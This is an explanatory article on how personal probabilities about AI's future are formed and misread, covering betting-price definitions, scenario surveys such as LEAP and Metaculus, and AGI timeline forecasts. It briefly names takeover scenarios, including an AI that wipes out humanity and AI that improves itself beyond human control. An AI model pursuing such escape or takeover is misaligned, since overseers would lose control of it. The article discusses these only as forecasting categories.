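# Personal probabilities for the future of AI, and the case that progress could stall for a decade

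## What a personal probability about AI's future means

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often do so in percentages. One researcher might put 30% on AI matching people at most cognitive work by 2030, while another might put 20% on the best systems hardly improving for the next ten years. These figures are subjective, or personal, probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 100% that measure how strongly a particular person expects something. They are not frequencies, because nobody can repeat the next decade a thousand times and count the outcomes, as one could with dice. The futures in dispute range from a stall to a sharp acceleration, with a slowdown and steady growth in between. A stall means no clear rise in the best systems' measured abilities over a stated period. Many forecasts also concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches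 people at most or all cognitive work, though each forecaster tends to define it a little differently.

### Betting prices

Betting gives "20%" a more precise meaning than "fairly unlikely". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic definition, in which a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if AI abilities show no clear rise between 2027 and 2037. Someone who thinks $20 is the fair price, and would either buy or sell at that price, has a probability of 20% (odds of 4 to 1 against). They must be willing to do both, because a person who would only buy at $20 may think the ticket is worth $60.

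Often a person has no single fair price for the ticket. They might buy it at $10 but refuse to sell it below $35. Their probability is then imprecise, and reporting it as "20%" hides that. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, splits the future into three scenarios but says the author's percentages could easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

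A bet can also misrepresent someone's probability when the value of the payoff depends on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in the UK who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. Bets on AI have a milder form of this problem, since $100 might be worth much more or much less to the winner in a world where machines do most paid work. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would trade at it. Bets on "never" are harder to fix. A ticket on "AGI never arrives" can lose but can't ever pay out, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* concede that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for an event that nobody could verify. A bet on "not before 2100" could in principle be settled.

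Prices on rival outcomes also constrain each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 51% to a claim and 51% to its denial. They would pay $1.02 for two $1 tickets, one on each. Only one ticket will pay out, so they lose two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall 20%, a slowdown 40%, steady growth 35% and acceleration 25%, which adds up to 120%. A bookmaker could sell this person a $100 ticket on each scenario, collect $120 and pay out $100. If the figures added up to 80%, the bookmaker would instead buy all four tickets for $80 and collect $100. Probabilities are called coherent when they obey the rules of the probability calculus and so can't be exploited by a Dutch book.

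Probabilities for a list of scenarios should total 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios must come true. "Progress slows" and "governments restrict AI" could both happen, so the probabilities on a list that includes them may properly add to more than 100%. A list can also leave out possibilities. If it contains only steady growth and acceleration, a forecaster who spreads 100% over it implicitly treats a slowdown as impossible. One solution is to divide a single measured quantity into bands (no clear gain, some gain but less than the earlier trend, and so on) and add an "other" category for cases where the measurement itself breaks down.

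Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Someone could put 95% on a ten-year stall starting tomorrow, make all their other beliefs consistent with it, and never be open to a Dutch book. To fit the world, probabilities must also be calibrated, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time.

### Forecasts by year and forecasts by scenario

Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. These figures don't need to add to 100%, because the 50% includes the 25%. Divided into periods that don't overlap, the forecast is 25% by 2030, 25% from 2031 to 2040, 40% after 2040, and 10% never. The median year is 2040, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

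A median date for AGI doesn't show whether the forecaster expects progress to be steady or to stall along the way. Someone who expects steady progress can still give a late date if they think AGI requires much more ability than AI has now. For example, if ability stands at 100 on some scale in 2026, rises by 5 points every year, and AGI requires 220, then AGI arrives in 2050 without a stall.

Two people can give the same median year for AGI and still disagree sharply about how likely a stall is. In the invented example below, Vera and Wim agree on how likely AGI is by 2050 under each scenario for the coming decade. They differ only in how likely they think each scenario is.

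| Scenario for 2027–2037 | Chance of AGI by 2050 in that scenario | Vera's probability | Wim's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| Steady growth or faster | 80% | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 overall | | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 2 + 24 + 24 = 50 for Vera and 8 + 6 + 36 = 50 for Wim. Both would answer "2050", so a survey that asked only for the year would not show that Wim thinks a ten-year stall is four times as likely as Vera does.

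The second column of the table lists conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated condition is met. Published forecasts are often conditional, and people who repeat them often leave out the condition. For instance, 80,000 Hours gives its fastest scenario a 40% chance "absent a major pause". To turn that into an unconditional forecast, one also needs the chance of a pause and the scenario's chance if a pause happens. If these were 25% and 4% (both numbers invented), the unconditional forecast would be 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 4%, or 31%. So a person who quotes 40% and a person who quotes 31% may hold the same view.

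### Stopping, slowing and changing little

"AI is hitting a wall" can mean at least three things: that abilities stop rising (a stall, which many writers call a "plateau"), that they rise more slowly than before (a slowdown), or that they rise but barely affect the economy.

The difference between a stall and a slowdown is large over ten years. An 80,000 Hours author expects that if AI cannot contribute to AI research by about 2028–2032, progress will slow gradually rather than halt suddenly. In the more severe version, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. A decade at that pace would still bring three or four years' worth of progress at the old speed. Systems have changed so much in the last three or four years that it would be strange to call this a stall.

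The claim about the economy is also separate. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which software engineers spend half their working time coding and AI makes them ten times as productive at it. The other half of their work takes as long as before, so a job that took 100 hours now takes 55, and output per hour rises by a factor of only about 1.8. The economic effect could also keep growing after abilities stall, because companies could spend years learning to use the AI that already exists. Productivity statistics are therefore poor evidence about whether abilities have stalled, and test scores are poor evidence about productivity.

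### Measuring ability

To tell a stall from a slowdown, forecasters need some measure of AI ability, and two are very common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of them, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each takes. They then run an AI model six times on every task and fit an S-shaped curve for its chance of success against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster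 than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models score near the maximum, and the test can no longer separate them. To address this, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. A model scores higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, so a statistical model has to estimate capability and difficulty together. Models that never took the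 same test can be compared through chains of tests shared with other models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the units are a convention, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

The time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on its limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software, and estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with success criteria that a program can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the chart badly misleading about real work, and data from inside AI companies partly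 support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR had already measured a 50% horizon beyond 16 hours, which it considers the limit of its older task suite's reliability. OpenAI's figure is much lower than the benchmark suggests, but it had doubled from 23% in March. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse where the work called for judgement.

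Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, one needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI ability, and this seems right. The problem is most serious for claims about a slowdown, because a steady climb can look like a slowing one if the units vary in size along the scale. It matters less for claims about a strict stall, which require only a ranking that shows newer systems are not clearly better than older ones.

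### Reasoning from causes and from past cases

80,000 Hours attributes the rise in these measures to more computation and better algorithms. Developers have increased the computation they use to train leading models more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it go about three times as far each year. Together, these gains have increased effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) about twelvefold a year. Progress also depends on data. Models first learn from text on the internet, and developers now also generate data by having a model attempt, say, 100,000 maths problems and training the next model on the correct attempts. Using more computation to answer a question also helps. OpenAI showed that its o1 model got steadily more accurate on coding problems as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. Because the drivers multiply,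 weakness in one usually slows progress without stopping it. If training computation grew by only 1.5 times a year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year. In practice, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need computation to run the experiments that improve them.

Someone who forecasts by asking how long each of these drivers can continue is taking the inside view, which means building a model of the causes and working out what it implies. The author at 80,000 Hours openly prefers this to relying on expert surveys. The obvious danger is leaving out a cause. In 2024 many people saw the returns to larger training runs on text weakening and concluded that AI progress was stalling. They hadn't accounted for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which was just starting to produce much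 better reasoning.

A forecaster taking the outside view sets the mechanism aside and looks at how often something happened in comparable past cases, which is called the base rate. If a forecaster collected 20 technologies that had improved quickly for a decade or more, and 4 of them then went ten years without a clear gain, the base rate for a ten-year stall would be 20% (again, invented numbers). This guards against being swayed by a persuasive story about causes, but the result can depend mostly on which cases the forecaster treats as comparable. A forecaster who counts only the years since deep learning took off will find hardly anything that looks like a stall, but the whole history of AI includes the early 2000s, when AI was "famously dead", as 80,000 Hours puts it.

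Most forecasters use both views, sometimes within a single argument. In discussing what might replace today's drivers, 80,000 Hours notes that a new one has appeared every year or two and expects at least one more by 2030. That is a base rate drawn from a few cases and used within a causal model. Forecasters who all start from the same 20% will lower it if they trust that short run of cases, and raise it if they think the run was luck or that each new driver needed a jump in computation that can't be repeated.

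## How the future is divided into scenarios and put to panels

In most surveys, the designers, not the forecasters, decide how many scenarios there are, what happens in each, and where one ends and the next begins. Those choices affect the percentages forecasters give, because someone who expects AI to stall can report that only if one of the scenarios includes a stall.

### Five worlds

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak described five extreme futures. They took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who described five possible worlds for the theory of computation in 1995. In AI-Fizzle, progress in AI soon stalls and the technology disappoints, much as nuclear power did, though it still has a significant impact. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one, but it remains a tool and does mostly good. In AI-Dystopia, similar technology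 brings mass surveillance and job losses while enriching a tiny elite. In Singularia, AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilisation, and it treats people kindly. In Paperclipalypse, a comparable AI wipes out humanity.

Impagliazzo's worlds corresponded to mathematical conjectures that exclude each other. Aaronson and Barak warn that theirs are looser, since humanity could end up in a mixture of them, in none of them, or move from one to another. They declined to give probabilities, but users of the forecasting website Metaculus have done so in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). By July 2025 the question had 230 forecasters, and their combined forecast was 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia, 16.5% for Paperclipalypse and 11.8% for AI-Fizzle. In November 2025, Metaculus listed only the top three worlds, with 30.6% for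 Futurama, 24.4% for AI-Dystopia and 19% for Singularia. That left 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together, and since neither could be above 19%, AI-Fizzle was between 7% and 19%. The question resolves on 1 January 2050.

The 12% is the probability of AI-Fizzle, which is different from the chance of a stall. In AI-Fizzle, AI disappoints, perhaps because reliable systems cost too much to run or because governments hold them back, but its abilities could keep improving slowly throughout. AI could also stall from 2027 to 2037, recover, and still reach Futurama by 2050. Futurama is a world where AI passes the Turing test, proves hard theorems, and does many experts' tasks cheaply, so someone who thinks today's systems already come close to this could expect no further progress and still choose Futurama.

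The line between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is partly a matter of taste, and Aaronson and Barak accept that people might disagree about which of the two a given future is. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would go, Aaronson answered that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither. For forecasting what AI will be able to do, it makes more sense to add together the probabilities of worlds with similar technology. The July figures then become 12% for a fizzle, 52% for a revolution on the industrial scale, and about 36% for AI that improves itself beyond human control or need.

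### Scenarios without probabilities

Other lists sort futures by the pace of progress. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe four paths in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They made three of these concrete by extending trends in METR's time horizons, using evidence up to October 2025:

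- In the stall, the horizon stops at twice its level at the time of writing. In mid-2030, AI can complete half of the software tasks that take an expert four hours.
- In the slowdown, each doubling of the horizon takes 30% longer than the one before, and the software horizon reaches two days.
- If progress continues at the same pace, it reaches 24 days.

On the accelerating path, AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. The paths differ even more for some other kinds of work. When AI uses a computer to achieve a specific goal, its horizon in mid-2030 is three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows, and over a month if it continues.

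METR has since measured a time horizon on software tasks of more than 16 hours, so by this measure AI has already passed the level at which the OECD paper's scenario has it stall. A stall that began in 2027 would leave AI at a higher level, with different consequences for jobs and safety. Forecasters therefore need a start date for a "progress stalls" scenario before they can give it a probability.

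The probability of a stall also depends on which causes are counted. Hobbs and colleagues include technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution, and government policy, whether or not policymakers intend to stop progress. A probability for their stall would therefore include the chance of a deliberate pause, which 80,000 Hours leaves out of its forecasts. The two probabilities could differ a lot even if the forecasters agreed about the technology.

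Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four paths. They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of them, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. They note that training models to reason may not help much outside areas such as maths and coding, which would make a stall more likely. But they also note that at least some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, and that even disappointing returns to scale would bring some improvement. Those last two points are strong reasons to doubt a complete halt, but they give hardly any reason to doubt a slowdown.

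If a reader splits probability evenly over a list of scenarios, such as 25% for each of four, the result depends on who wrote the list. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in three groups, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. An even split over the groups would give a slowdown 33% and leave nothing for a stall. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, by contrast, includes a "Plateau", where AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

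### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel for numerical forecasts on scenarios. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which began in June 2025, is surveyed monthly and is due to run through 2028. At the report's first release it had 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

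The institute chose experts policymakers would likely consult, so the panel isn't a random sample of AI researchers. Its members seem to take the work seriously, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. They also disagree a lot. On questions where forecasters could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The average forecast can therefore be one that few of the experts share.

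One question in the first report concerned three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The table lists a few abilities from each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Compresses years of research into months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Handles about half of those that take an experienced person a day | Handles almost all of those that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
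| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Assist in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone adopts it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a professional.

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, in which, by their summary, progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Critics soon showed that the 28% was not, as it appeared, a forecast by hundreds of experts that AI had more than a one-in-four chance of stalling until 2030.

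### What the 28% measures

The institute asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities that the scenarios will happen. An election model might similarly predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and give her a 90% chance of winning. The answers also don't show how confident respondents were, since someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%.

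The best answer to a question about shares also depends on the scoring. The institute scores this one by squared error, so a forecaster's penalty is the square of the distance between their answer and the true share. To minimise the expected penalty, a forecaster should give the average share they expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks slow progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "slow" if it happens and 25% if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 25, or 36%, which is nearly twice her probability. If the institute scored by simple distance, her best answer would be 25%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be exactly that.

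Her answer would equal her probability if she expected the whole panel to agree and to be right. Some respondents may have assumed this, and others may have misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had read it as the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. Nobody can now tell how many respondents read the question each way, so the 28% probably combines answers to different questions.

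The words "best match" cause a separate problem. A panelist in 2030 who had seen no progress since 2025 would have to choose "slow", because it is the lowest option. Yet the slow scenario contains plenty of progress, including household robots that can make coffee and AI that can produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. One critic thought reaching even this level by 2030 was very unlikely. The institute replied that some people thought AI had already reached it.

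This disagreement continues. METR's 16-hour horizon suggests that AI has passed the slow scenario's mark for software, which is completing half of the jobs that take a day. But OpenAI's much lower figure for its own research tasks suggests that AI may still fall short on real freelance work.

There is a decent argument that the missing option did little harm. Anyone who expected AI to fall short of the slow scenario should have predicted that nearly everyone would choose "slow", as the closest of the three. An average of 28% suggests that few respondents thought this way. The critic answered that the list may have changed what people expected. If designers call a fairly ambitious scenario "slow" and put it at the bottom of the range, respondents may take it as the least that could reasonably happen. The low average can't settle this, because the list's influence could also have produced it.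 To find out, the institute would have to give half of a panel a list that includes a true stall and compare the two halves' answers.

The institute defended the design but changed how it reported the result. It wanted a question it could score, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. One of the report's authors added that asking about the panel separates a respondent's own stubbornness from what their peers will conclude. Another said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and to describe the 28% for the slow scenario as a share too.

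The institute also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. That seems fair for the report as a whole. But this question came closest to measuring the chance of a stall, and the 28% doesn't measure that chance, though people quote it as if it did.

### The same scenarios, asked as probabilities

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios but asked each respondent to assign a probability to each, which avoids the problem with vote shares. The average economist gave 61.4% to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, which has the same title, splits this into 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid, and gives the combined figure for the other groups. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February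 2026.

| Group | Respondents | Moderate or rapid | Slow (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 39% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% | 38% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 45% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 41% |

The groups are very close, although Karger and colleagues found much larger disagreements within each group. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, against LEAP's 23%, and the slow scenario 39%, against 28%. The wording may explain part of the gap for the rapid scenario. Respondents who expect some panelists to misjudge the outcome should predict a higher share for an unlikely scenario than the probability they give it. But random misjudgements would pull every share towards a third, so they could not bring the slow scenario from 39% down to 28%. The respondents and dates also differed, so it's hard to say how much the wording contributed.

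Karger and colleagues' figures still don't give the chance of a stall, because their list has the same lowest option. Nor is the 39% for slow progress an upper limit on that chance, because a stall could also occur under a faster scenario. The scenarios describe the level AI has reached by 2030, not how fast it is improving then. If abilities rose quickly until 2028 and then stopped, the world in 2030 might best match the moderate scenario even though progress had stalled.

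The survey helps separate forecasts about AI from forecasts about the economy. Economists expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and by only 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less from beliefs about the pace of AI progress. So an economist who forecasts ordinary growth may still expect very capable AI.

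In another LEAP question, which is closer to AI-Fizzle, experts compared AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. They gave a 15% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder, and a 32% chance that it would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press. The 15% is close to Metaculus' 12% for AI-Fizzle, but the dates and definitions differ so much that this is weak evidence of agreement.

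### Dates for AGI and the effects of wording

LEAP's AGI forecasts come with conditions that are easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both expert figures would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 50%). Their unconditional median year would be later than 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's forecast.

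The definition can move such dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For machines that could do the same for every occupation, it reached 50% only in 2116. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, the two dates should be about the same, and the researchers who ran the survey were surprised by the 69-year gap. Some people dispute that an occupation is only a set of tasks, and a job may well involve responsibility or trust that no list of tasks captures, but it's hard to believe that this alone explains the gap. A late date for AGI in a survey that asks about occupations, as LEAP's does, is therefore poor evidence that respondents expect progress to stall.

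Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on the form of the question. In research the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. When respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

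A LEAP co-author objected that this result reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities and shouldn't be taken as typical of survey wording. He is probably right that a forecast of 40% is less affected. But some forecasters put a ten-year stall at a few per cent, and people who answer in percentages often write 5% or 1% when they mean "very unlikely". Someone who gives a stall 2% on one form might give it 1 in 1,000 on another that also lists the odds of a lightning strike.

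## How individual forecasters build their numbers

Survey averages rarely come with reasons, but some individual forecasters publish their reasoning along with their numbers. Readers can then see how much of a forecast comes from data and how much from judgement.

### Scott Alexander's three dates

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, though he sees a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop.

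He starts from the exponential growth in METR's time horizons, which would bring AI to human level near the early end of his range if it continued. He thinks AI is in some sense already smart enough for most office jobs, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but it still gets confused, makes things up, and is bad at acting on its own and understanding its situation. His impression is that the faults nobody can measure well are shrinking about as fast as the time horizons are growing.

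AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research (recursive self-improvement). Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows how fast research goes when there is far more talent than computation. AGI could come later if improvement gets harder at the top of the human range, where there is less training data, if AI can't learn continuously on the job, or if a shortage of computation around 2028 slows algorithmic progress more than he expects. He gives 25% to dates after 2045, mostly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", but also to leave some room for the views of smart people who expect AI to be a normal technology.

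Alexander gives no numbers for these reasons, so he must have weighed them by feel. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a research group whose forecasts are discussed below. He says he sides with its member Eli Lifland, who gives later dates than its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. One reason is that Kokotajlo's dates depend on a long argument that Alexander can't entirely follow. Deferring to people who have studied a question more is reasonable, but it means his forecast and the group's shouldn't be counted as independent.

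### From cumulative to yearly chances

A figure such as "50% by 2034" is easier to interpret as a yearly chance, meaning the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Alexander gives a 75% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance that it won't have by the end of 2034. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the chance that it still won't have seven years later is therefore 50/75, or two-thirds. This is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 1 − (2/3)^(1/7), or 5.6%. In general, if a forecaster gives probability A by one date and a higher probability B by a date n years later, the yearly chance in between is 1 − ((1 − B)/(1 − A))^(1/n).

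| Period | Chance of no AGI at the start | Chance of no AGI at the end | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | 100% | 75% | At least 13% |
| 2028–2034 | 75% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2035–2045 | 50% | 25% | 6.1% |

The 13% is a minimum because Alexander wrote partway through 2026, less than two years before the end of 2027. So on his numbers, the yearly chance of AGI falls by more than half after 2027.

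A drop like this can occur even when the forecaster doesn't expect progress to slow. In an invented example, a forecaster sees a 40% chance that present methods are good enough, in which case AGI has a 40% chance of arriving each year, and a 60% chance that something important is missing, in which case the yearly chance is only 3%. The overall chance in the first year is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 3%, or about 18%. After five years without AGI, the probability that present methods are good enough falls to 6%, and the overall yearly chance falls to about 5%. The estimate falls because the forecaster has become more confident that something important is missing, not because progress slowed in either case.

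*AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a blog post from around the end of 2025, gives probabilities for AI that is better than more than 90% of people at more than 90% of tasks, including many physical ones. It puts the chance at 15% by the end of 2027, 30% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The chance of such AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, therefore starts at about 8% and falls to 6%, then 3%. The author thinks that if it hasn't arrived within five years, present methods have probably hit a limit that only a breakthrough can get past, and breakthroughs could take much longer.

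Alexander's yearly chance, by contrast, stays at about 6% from 2028 to 2045. By his own reasoning, seven more years without AGI should make a wall more likely and lower the yearly chance further, unless cheaper computing or new ideas raise it. He doesn't discuss this, and three round percentages are probably too coarse to support much interpretation. His "modal scenario", which has AGI in 2031, is more clearly in tension with his percentages. The mode is the most likely outcome, but he puts 25 percentage points on the less than two years up to the end of 2027 and only 25 on the next seven years combined. To be the most likely year, 2031 would need more than half of the points for those seven years. He probably means that 2031 is a typical date, not the most likely one.

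Yearly chances can also help settle which bets a forecaster should accept. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that someone with Alexander's numbers should bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But Alexander defines AGI by what AI could do, and he forecasts separately how long it would take to spread. He gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. Multiplying that by his chance of AGI by 2027 gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by then and does half of those jobs by 2030. His real figure might be somewhat higher, since AI that improved itself that quickly might also spread quickly, but a bet at 25% would still misrepresent his view.

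### The AI Futures Project's extrapolations

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It mainly concerns what the group calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

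They begin with METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI is now improving about twice as fast as it used to, and calculate that AI's own contribution has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then estimate the date of the milestone in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing promising ideas) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
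| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the group's own simulation | February 2027 (median) |

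Davidson's model has an extra condition, which is that better software alone can keep AI improving itself.

Nobody knows the right values for many of the simulation's inputs, so each run draws them from ranges that the forecasters chose and produces one possible history of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, then check when those runs reach the milestone. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is why it reaches the milestone so soon. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because in most of the first set of runs the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

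Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the simulation is roughly right. But even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the simulation had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. A result that unlikely may mean that the simulation or the measurement is wrong, and filtering doesn't account for either possibility. The measurement is certainly imprecise. METR wrote in its report, which the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that it would not have been surprised if the total speed-up were really 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters have to take much on trust.

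All things considered, Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached these figures by judging how much weight to give each method in the table, not by applying a formula. They suspect, for example, that the exponential curve for productivity is too cautious and that the reports behind it are too optimistic. They also relied on METR's guess that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

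Nearly all of the six rough methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them use recent data from the same company, so if Anthropic's last year was unusual, or METR misread it, most of the dates are wrong together. The table therefore contains something like two or three independent pieces of evidence, not six. The forecasters know these problems well, and it is understandable that the agreement would influence them.

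Mowshowitz read the same report and came to a lower number. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the probability of the milestone in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks the November revisions went in the right direction, though he worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of those who made large changes should have made them months earlier. AI companies had been describing this pace for months, so METR's report contained little that was new to anyone who believed them. How much forecasters should revise depends on how much the evidence surprised them, so two people can reach similar forecasts after reading the same report even if one revised far more than the other.

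### A moving median with a changing milestone

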